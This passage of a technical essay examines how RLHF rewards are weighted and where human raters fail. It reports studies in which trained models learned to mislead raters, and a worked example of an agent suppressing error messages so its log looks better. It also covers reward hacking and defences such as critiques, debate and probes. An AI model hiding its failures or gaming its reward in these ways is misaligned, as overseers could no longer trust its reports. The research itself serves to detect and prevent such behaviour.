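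One way to weight human feedback would be to ask raters how sure they are and give confident verdicts more influence. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* does this with model judges, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest that doing it with people is risky. On QuALITY, RLHF increased the number of wrong answers that raters accepted with 100% confidence, so weighting by confidence would have given some of the worst verdicts the most influence. On programming problems, RLHF mainly increased the number of wrong programs that raters accepted with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

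The payments probably inflated raters' confidence both before and after RLHF. A programming rater earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage undecided answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The payments don't explain the change after RLHF, because they stayed the same.

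Better payments would make raters more honest about their doubts. They wouldn't help a rater who has no doubts because the argument is convincing.

### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what RLHF then rewards. Let $G$ be the true value of everything the agent did. The rater sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and arrives at an expected value $G_{\text{obs}}$. RLHF trains the policy to raise $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater can err in two directions:

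$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the work, and $E^-$ the amount by which the rater underestimates it. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF produces with the policy that is truly best, and define two faults:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more on average.
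- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the policy less on average than the best policy, but its true value is lower.

As an example of deceptive inflation, suppose an agent has to install two packages and the rater reads only the log. The first installation works. The agent can attempt the second openly, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that suppresses error messages. A success looks the same in the log either way. Skipping the second package counts as 0, an open failure as −5, and a hidden failure as −6, because hiding the error makes the failure worse.

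If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who thinks both equally likely scores the silent log at ½ × 0 + ½ × (−6) = −3. An error in plain view scores −5, so training favours hiding errors. This holds as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6, so even a rater who is 80% sure of one will score the silent log above a visible error.

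A very suspicious rater causes the opposite fault. Suppose a successful second installation is worth 5, a failure is worth -1 and always shows in the log, and the attempt works half the time. By default, a success leaves no trace in the log. The agent can switch on a long log that proves the success, but this is a nuisance that reduces the value by 1. When the log shows no trace of the installation, the rater believes there is only a 10% chance that it succeeded, and so values that outcome at 0.5.

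| Agent's choice | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the second package | 0 | 0.5 |

Training favors the long log, although the default log is better for the user, a failure called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. If a more trusting rater puts the chance at 90%, the rater estimates that silence is worth 4.5, and the agent does best by skipping the package.

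Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that comparisons are unlimited, and that raters choose according to a standard formula in which larger perceived differences make the choice more predictable. The proof doesn't show how often the faults occur in practice. The paper's experiments are small simulations without human raters, though the simulated agents switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

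When the rater's beliefs were known exactly, a procedure that corrected for them found the best action in three of four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the rater would mind the suppression. Real raters' beliefs are also hard to know and differ between people. Showing the rater the commands as well as the log would be simpler, but reading them takes time, and a rater who is short of time will still see only part of the work.

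### Ratings that come before the results

Liang and colleagues studied advice that users can judge only after acting on it. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see the product details. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution may be delighted to hear that two of the options have it, then find out after buying that neither does.

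The researchers trained models on two kinds of feedback from a judge, the language model Llama-3.1-70B, which stood in for a person. In one, the judge rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the judge first saw a simulation of some of what followed, such as whether the product met the requirement. Then 200 people tried chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, rated them from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated them again.

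| Feedback in training | First rating | Rating after the result | True utility | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it. The first ratings are almost identical, so people who rated immediately couldn't tell a chatbot that misled them from one that served them well. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

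The simulation helps because the judge no longer has to predict the outcome. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but the simulated result doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore works even when the simulation is partly wrong.

This is convincing for televisions, where a table lists each set's resolution, but there is no such table for advice about opening a second bakery. A confident tone wouldn't affect a simulation of the second shop, but the simulation could overestimate how well new branches do. It would then reward every recommendation to open one, however modestly worded, and training would bias the model towards that recommendation instead of towards a confident style. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

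### Persuasion by current models

The models that Wen and colleagues trained were weak by today's standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive much newer ones are. Its four experiments covered nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI model or a human tried to raise a participant's agreement with a statement about UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had helped choose the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, conversations with the AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as conversations with canvassers did.

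Across the human and AI groups, persuasion was more closely correlated with the number of factual claims per conversation ($R^2$ = 0.89) than with the number of accurate claims ($R^2$ = 0.75). Participants had almost no sense of which partners were misinforming them. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up was 0.05. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. If a rater scores bakery advice by how informative it feels, invented footfall figures will score as high as real ones.

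When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Showing raters only short outputs would probably help, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best human group. The researchers also restricted length and speed together, so the result can't establish that the AI became less persuasive because it made fewer claims.

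The study doesn't measure how often raters accept wrong outputs. Nobody asked or paid the participants to look for errors, and a policy statement has no correct answer to check it against. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead without being told to. A rater with a search engine and a reason to be careful might do considerably better.

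Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about training, which uses ratings given right after reading, when the effect is strongest.

### Critiques and debate

The main reply to this evidence is that raters can be helped, for example with critiques written by a second model. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries of texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Leike, who worked on the study, reports in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that raters with critiques found more flaws in summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries to which people had deliberately added a subtle flaw. He considered the effect fairly small at that stage. McAleese and colleagues later applied the idea to programs in *LLM Critics Help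 Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most methods for helping raters haven't been tested on such errors. This matters because RLHF removed many of the obvious mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so an aid that mostly finds obvious mistakes would have less to find after training.

In the same talk, Leike recommends a way of measuring whether an aid works on tasks without an answer key:

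1. Take a real question and a model's answer to it.
2. Make a copy of the answer with a flaw that is hard to see.
3. Show each rater either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random, with or without the aid.
4. Count how often raters find the flaw.

For the bakery, a developer could change one assumption in a sales forecast and see whether critiques help raters notice the change. The trial gives an estimate of the false positive rate for advice, which is otherwise very hard to get. The estimate depends on the quality of the planted flaws, and Leike concedes that those in the summary experiment weren't always hard to find. An audience member added that an assistant might notice the alteration without understanding what was wrong with the text. The original answer may also contain flaws, so a rater who objects to it isn't necessarily mistaken.

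Leike worries more about how to know when to trust the assistant. If raters can't check its criticisms either, they need another model to help them check those, and so on. The assistant might also learn to recognise tasks where nobody can check it, and behave differently on them.

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments in front of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. A member of Leike's audience said he often listens to physicists on subjects he doesn't understand, and has learned to get two of them to argue. The results with human judges conflict. Parrish and colleagues found that debate didn't help in *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (2022). Michael and colleagues found that it did in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), as did Khan and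 colleagues in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

Wen and colleagues built their task-specific reward from human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the policy trained with that reward misled people. The two results are compatible because the policy had no opponent. Another model with access to the passage could have pointed out that a quotation was invented. It is less clear whether debate still works when both sides can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes, since the judge then has to decide which to check.

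An automatic warning would save the rater this work. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect misleading programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF. Similar probes are almost perfect (99.3% on a standard measure) at detecting the bad outputs of a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

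### Whether help earns advice a higher weight

If a developer weights feedback by rater accuracy, an aid raises the weight of feedback on advice only if it makes the raters who use it more accurate. Helping them find more flaws isn't enough, because some critiques describe flaws that don't exist, and raters who believe them will reject good advice.

The bakery rater described earlier accepts 40% of unsound advice and rejects 20% of sound advice. If critiques lowered the first figure to 20% but raised the second to 30%, the index would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, and the rater would need about a third fewer samples to give an equally clear signal. A weight tied to the index would rise by a quarter. But the gain of 0.10 is smaller than the fall in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where RLHF would have lowered the raters' index by 0.15 to 0.31 if half of the outputs had been correct. A developer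 who measured the gain from critiques before training, and set the weight accordingly, could give more influence to raters who had become less accurate.

A measurement can therefore justify a higher weight only if it uses outputs from a policy that has already trained against the aided raters. Liang and colleagues come closest. They trained a chatbot against a judge that saw simulated results, and people who then used the chatbot made better choices and regretted fewer of them. However, the judge was a model, and the products had facts to check. For critiques and debate, the evidence so far supports a higher weight on particular points but not on advice as a whole. If a critic objects that the monthly loan repayment is too low, the rater can confirm it, and that objection deserves almost as much weight as a failed test. But if the critic, the rater and the policy all assume that the street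 will stay busy, no one will object to the forecast, so the absence of objections doesn't justify a higher weight on the advice as a whole.

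## Ways to scale the training signal

A developer who has measured how often raters misjudge bakery advice can use the result in two different ways, both called weighting. The first sets how much a rater's score counts relative to another judge's score of the same advice. The second sets how much training on advice counts relative to training on programs.

### Two uses of a weight

Suppose two judges score the same piece of advice, and each score is the true quality plus an error. If the errors average zero and are independent of each other, the most accurate weighted average gives each score a weight proportional to the inverse of its error variance:

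$$\hat q = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the scores, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their errors. If the standard deviations are 1 point and 2 points, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has an error variance of 0.8, lower than the better judge's variance of 1. A plain average of the two scores has a variance of 1.25, so it is worse than ignoring the weaker judge.

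The formula depends on both conditions. If both judges overrate confident advice by one point, every weighted average of their scores also overrates it by one point.

Weighting different tasks has no such justification, because an invoice program and a piece of bakery advice aren't two measurements of the same thing. If $R_1$ is the policy's average reward on programs and $R_2$ its average reward on advice, training with weights tries to increase

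$$w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2$$

Suppose some change to the policy would raise $R_1$ by 1 point and lower $R_2$ by 3. With equal weights the total falls by 2, so training discourages the change. With weights of 1 and 0.25 the total rises by 0.25, so training favors it. The weights therefore determine how much loss on one task is acceptable for a gain on another. A developer who picks 0.25 only because ratings of advice are unreliable has also decided that a point of advice is worth a quarter of a point of programming. If the tasks never conflict, the weights affect only how fast the policy improves at each.

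### Four simple methods

The bluntest method is to train only on checked outputs. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a trusted checker has judged output $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g_i$ be the gradient term that makes the output more probable. The update is then

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i c_i A_i g_i$$

A developer can drop whole domains that are hard to check, such as advice, from reinforcement learning, or drop only single outputs that the checker can't evaluate, such as a program that is still running when the time limit expires. Dropping single outputs lets the policy avoid a penalty by producing outputs that the checker can't evaluate.

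A developer can also change a domain's share of the prompts. If domain $k$ supplies a share $s_k$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \propto \sum_k s_k\, \mathbb{E}_k[A g]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over outputs in that domain. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes this kind of control in the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. The Chinese company StepFun sampled domains at different rates, and moved from nine text examples per multimodal example to equal numbers.

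One of the remaining two methods multiplies the reward by a weight $w$, so that training uses $w r_i$, and the other multiplies the advantage by $w$, so that training uses $w A_i$.

Cutting a domain's share of the batch to a quarter of its original size gives the same average update as multiplying its advantages by 0.25, but it makes the update noisier and requires fewer ratings. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 pieces of advice, and the random part of each one's contribution to the update has standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying all 1,000 advantages by 0.25 gives a total standard deviation of about $7.9\sigma$. Using only 250 pieces at full weight gives about $15.8\sigma$, twice as much, but needs a quarter of the ratings. A smaller share is probably better when experts do the rating, while a multiplier makes more sense when the ratings already exist.

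Only relative weights matter much in practice. Developers commonly train with an Adam-family optimiser, as Cai and colleagues did, and these optimisers divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If a developer multiplied every domain's advantages by 0.25, the optimiser would largely undo the change.

### Why GRPO cancels a weight on the reward

Multiplying the reward by a weight has the same effect as multiplying the advantage by it when the advantage is just the reward minus an average, because the weight carries through the subtraction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which cancels a weight applied to the reward.

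Take four pieces of advice with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, and multiply the rewards by 0.2. They become 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is also 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, exactly as they were before. The same happens with any positive weight $w$ and any constant $c$ that apply to the whole group:

$$\frac{(w r_i + c) - \text{mean}(w r + c)}{\text{std}(w r + c)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

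Cai and colleagues cite this derivation as their reason for keeping their own corrections out of the standardisation step. In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight still has a slight effect, but it is negligible at ordinary weights. A developer could easily overlook the problem because the recorded rewards shrink as intended while the updates stay the same.

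The same cancellation may have misled researchers about what language models can learn. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, studied models that should answer a question only when they are sure enough. The prompt states a target $t$, such as 0.9, and the model either answers or abstains. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, which is −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward for answering is

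$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ exceeds $t$, so the best policy answers when its chance of being right is above the target.

Wu et al. had earlier used GRPO to train a model, but it ignored the target. They attributed this to the difficulty of training on many targets at once, and other researchers had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every target. He et al. offer a simpler explanation. In a group with two wrong answers and two abstentions, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0 at a target of 0.5, and −9, −9, 0 and 0 at a target of 0.9. After standardisation, both groups have advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the policy doesn't learn that mistakes are penalised more heavily at the higher target. Only groups containing a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention preserve some of the difference, and these were rare and became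 rarer during training.

He and colleagues dropped the division but still subtracted the mean. The two groups above then have advantages of ±0.5 and ±4.5. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their version of Qwen3-4B-Base abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The behavior of the model trained with Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed with the target.

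With the division dropped, prompts with high targets produced the largest updates and could outweigh the rest. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all rewards for a prompt by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 over the course of training. This weight changes only how much each prompt influences the policy, not which decision is best on it. When $b$ was fixed at 1 from the start, the model had more trouble learning when to abstain, as one would expect when the signal on high-target prompts is reduced. Because of the scaling, the gain over the older method may not come from dropping the division alone.

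A developer who wants to give advice a weight of 0.2 can therefore multiply either the advantages or the rewards by 0.2. Multiplying the advantages after standardisation gives ±0.2. Multiplying the rewards and dropping the division by the standard deviation gives ±0.1, compared with ±0.5 for an unweighted group. Dropping the division also fixes the near-tie between opinions described earlier, since rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 then give advantages of only ±0.01. But it also makes the scale of each reward matter, so a reward model whose scores run from −10 to 10 would, even if nobody intended it, have far more influence than tests that return 0 or 1.

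### Correcting for known error rates

A correction tries to undo a checker's errors instead of reducing its influence. Cai and colleagues derive two corrections from the checker model described earlier, in which the checker accepts wrong outputs at rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b$. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

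The forward correction leaves the reward alone and multiplies the gradient term by $b$ if the checker accepted the output and by $b - 1$ if it rejected it. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the values are:

| | Observed reward | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted output | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Rejected output | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for a correct output | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
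| Average for a wrong output | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The lower half of the table shows why the corrections work. Under the backward correction, a correct output has an 80% chance of earning 1.29 and a 20% chance of earning −0.14, for an average of 1. A wrong output averages 0, so the average rewards match the true ones. Under the forward correction, correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones −0.7. The policy learns by making wrong outputs less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which is easier to estimate for a matching program.

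At each step, TinyV, the small checking model from Xu and colleagues' study, rechecks a random 10% of the rejected answers to estimate what share of correct answers the matching program rejects. Suppose the program accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and TinyV judges 15 of the 40 rechecked answers to be correct. Scaling up gives 150 wrongful rejections, so the estimated rate is 150 / (600 + 150) = 0.2. This calculation assumes that the program never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is right.

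The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the four models that Cai and colleagues trained with real checkers.

| Model | Untrained | Matching program | TinyV alone | Program with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
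| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction beat the plain matching program by between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Replacing the program with the model judge made every result worse and left Llama below its untrained score. Appeals without the correction helped only one model, perhaps because TinyV also overturned correct rejections. On a second measure, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, the correction beat the matching program for two models and fell slightly behind it for the other two.

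It isn't clear that these gains come from correcting errors. The forward correction amounts to subtracting $1-b$, here 0.8, from the observed reward, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. The backward correction subtracts another constant and divides by 0.7, so once training has subtracted an average, it only makes the steps about 1.43 times as large. On average, both corrections therefore update the model in the same direction as the uncorrected rewards. Unlike those rewards, though, neither goes through GRPO's standardisation.

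The difference between GRPO and the forward correction could matter a great deal on hard prompts. When a checker accepts one output in eight, GRPO gives that output an advantage of +2.65, and the forward correction gives it 0.2. A mistaken acceptance therefore does much less damage with the forward correction. When the checker rejects all eight, GRPO provides no training signal, while the forward correction lowers the probability of every output. Cai and colleagues compared their corrections with uncorrected GRPO. To separate these effects from the correction itself, a study would also need runs that drop the standardisation and ignore the error rates.

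The backward correction is also more sensitive to bad estimates. In tests with known error rates, it lost accuracy when the researchers overestimated those rates, because dividing by a smaller number makes every step larger and noisier. The forward correction's results barely changed when the estimate of $b$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, with a true value of 0.2. In the test with format-dependent rejections described earlier, the forward correction reached 31.9% and the backward correction reached 31.2%.

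The backward correction amplifies the signal from less accurate checkers, while a weight for checkability reduces it. With the invented error rates used earlier, the invoice tests have an index of 0.85 and the bakery rater 0.40. The correction multiplies the tests' signal by 1/0.85, or 1.18, and the rater's by 1/0.40, or 2.5. A developer who then weighted each task by its index, to be cautious, would cancel the correction and return to the uncorrected rewards.

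Uncorrected rewards are already weighted by accuracy, because random errors shrink the average signal in proportion to the index. GRPO's division doesn't remove this weighting. If half of the outputs are correct, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong outputs is 2 with a perfect checker, about 1.7 with the tests and about 0.8 with the rater. Multiplying the rater's advantages by 0.25 would cut that gap to 0.2. When errors are random, the extra weight penalises the rater a second time for the same inaccuracy. Only systematic errors, which don't shrink the signal in this way, could justify it.

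### Penalising disagreement among reward models

An error rate describes a whole kind of output. Other methods estimate how far to trust a score for each output separately. Coste and colleagues proposed training several reward models and distrusting the scores on which they disagree, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). In the version that researchers call uncertainty-weighted optimisation, the reward is the mean score minus a multiple of the variance:

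$$r = \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k) - \lambda\,\text{var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

Suppose three reward models all score one piece of bakery advice 0.6, and score another 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The second piece has a higher mean, 0.7, but its variance is about 0.047. Subtracting $\lambda = 3$ times the variance lowers its reward to 0.56, below the 0.6 for the advice on which the models agree. GRPO's standardisation does not cancel this penalty, as it would a weight on a whole group, because the penalty differs between answers to the same prompt.

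The penalty can detect only errors that the reward models don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that policies still exploited features that every member of an ensemble wrongly scored highly. If all three models were trained on ratings from people who favour a confident tone, they'll give confident advice similar scores and the penalty will be close to zero.

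### Reward models that could easily change their minds

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a method that uses a single reward model. For each output, it estimates how much that model would have to change to flip the sign of the output's advantage, which would reverse the update.

A reward model usually ends with a simple step. It turns the output into a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies them by a set of coefficients to get the score. Ono and colleagues consider changes to these coefficients only. Let $A$ be an output's reward minus the group average, without division by the standard deviation, and let $d$ be the distance between the output's features and the group's average features. The smallest change in the coefficients that flips the sign is

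$$D = \frac{|A|}{d}$$

The method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/D$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of change the developer wants to guard against. An output keeps nearly all of its advantage if that advantage is large and the output's features are ordinary, and loses more otherwise.

Suppose two pieces of advice both score 0.3 above the group average, one at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 3. Their values of $D$ are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the weights are 0.83 and 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, they are 0.5 and −0.5. The negative weight means that training makes the unusual piece less likely, even though the reward model rated it above average.

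Ono and colleagues deliberately let weights fall below zero, and they choose $\epsilon$ so that a fixed fraction of the outputs in each batch gets a negative weight. They describe the method as giving less weight to unreliable outputs, but a negative weight reverses the update. In a test of different group sizes, this happened to 40% of the outputs in each batch.

The effect is strangest when an output scores close to the average, because the weighting can reverse the sign of its advantage. The weighted advantage is $A - \epsilon d$ for an output above the average and $A + \epsilon d$ for one below it. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, a piece of advice at a distance of 1 that scores 0.01 above average gets an advantage of −0.14, while one at the same distance that scores 0.01 below average gets +0.14. Someone who only distrusted the comparison would set both advantages to zero, which is what clipping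 the weights at zero would do.

The method nevertheless did well in experiments. The researchers used a "gold" judge, either a large reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained a smaller reward model on the judge's preferences and trained policies against the smaller model. They then measured how often the gold judge preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person. The tasks were summarising posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). Two earlier defences are BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO, which uses the reward model's training data to find uncertain scores.

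| Task and policy | Before training | No weighting | Ensemble penalty | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
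| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, it clearly lost to BSPO and did no better than training without weights. Its lead with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is small enough to be due to chance. The AlpacaFarm results are more informative, because ordinary training there made the policies worse than they were at the start, and SignCert-PO prevented this.

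The ensemble penalty did badly on summaries, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because the researchers used three smaller reward models to keep their combined size comparable to that of the single model. However, larger reward models didn't improve the penalty's results on summaries with the smallest policy.

The researchers also used the gold judge's verdicts to choose the settings for every method. A developer who has only ratings of bakery advice has no gold judge, and might choose a worse value of $\epsilon$. SignCert-PO did not remove the need for other safeguards either. When the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the starting model very low, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

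Part of SignCert-PO's success seems to come from keeping the policy to outputs that the reward model can still judge. During ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fell towards 50%, while under SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. The gains were largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. The method adds negligible computation, since the features it uses are already available when the reward model calculates a score.

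$D$ measures how firm the reward model's preference is, but a firm preference can still be wrong. If years of ratings have trained a reward model to score confident advice higher, flipping the sign would take a large change, so SignCert-PO would leave the resulting update almost unchanged.

### Letting the checker outrank the reward model

When a checker and a reward model can both judge the same output, a developer could train on a weighted sum of their scores. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried this on mathematics problems in *Hybrid Reinforcement* and found that it hardly helped. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with easily matched answers, giving the checker, an answer-matching program, 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. The model trained with the best of these three mixtures scored 58.7 on ordinary benchmarks and 61.4 on problems whose answers are hard to match, compared with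 58.3 and 61.0 for the model trained with the checker alone.

Their own method, HERO, gives the checker priority instead. It sorts the outputs for a prompt into accepted and rejected groups, and lets the reward model rank outputs only within each group. Let $s$ be the reward model's score, rescaled so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta + 2\delta s & \text{if the checker accepts} \\ -\delta + 2\delta s & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

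With $\delta = 0.05$, accepted outputs receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose the reward model scores two accepted solutions 3 and 7, and two rejected ones 2 and 6. The accepted solutions then receive 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones −0.05 and 0.05, so the rejected solution that scored 6 still receives a lower reward than the accepted one that scored 3.

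The ordering fits the accuracy of the two judges. On 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats, one matching program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, for an index of 0.68. The reward model's index was about 0.5 at its best cut-off because it accepted a third of the wrong answers. But it also accepted more of the correct answers than the program did, so it could add information that the program lacked.

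The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, which stood at 48.2 on the easily matched tests and 47.1 on the others before reinforcement learning.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to match | Easy to match | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to match | Hard to match | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to match | Easy to match | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
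| Hard to match | Hard to match | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to match | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to match | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row and also had the best averages with a second, weaker model. Its lead was smallest on training problems that the checker could rarely judge. The reward model's scores had to be constrained. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-match problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

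$\delta$ works like a weight on the less reliable judge. Setting it to 0.05 gave better results than 0.1 or 0.2 on easily matched problems, but 0.1 was better than 0.05 on the mixed set, where the checker missed more correct answers.

A small $\delta$ can still give the reward model a large influence. If the checker rejects all four outputs and the reward model scores them 2, 3, 5 and 6, the rewards are −0.05, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.05. If training then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the advantages become −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. The reward model then has about as much influence on this group as the checker has on a group that it splits evenly. This lets the policy learn from prompts on which it would otherwise learn nothing, but only from the reward model's scores.

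HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Ordinary GRPO would cancel that weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting raised accuracy on hard-to-match problems from 69.4% to 73.2%. That is a difference of about ten problems out of 250, which could be due to chance.

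All of this concerns mathematics problems with an answer key. "Hard to match" here means that the answer is difficult for a program to compare with the key, which is a much smaller obstacle than having no key. If a checker sorted plans for the bakery by whether their sums were correct, HERO would rank a muddled plan with correct sums above an excellent plan with an arithmetic error.

The two-branch system in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, described earlier, separates the two kinds of reward by task, so a preference model's score can't override a checker's verdict on the same output. But both branches train the same policy, so the developer still has to balance their influence. StepFun used PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards within a group. Each branch's influence therefore depends on the scale of its rewards as well as its share of the prompts, even if nobody chose that scale as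 a weight.

### Weighting by the policy's own confidence

Some methods use the word "confidence" for a property of the policy, which has nothing to do with how well anyone can check the output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, multiply the reward by the probability that the policy gave to its own answer, adjusted for length:

$$s = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

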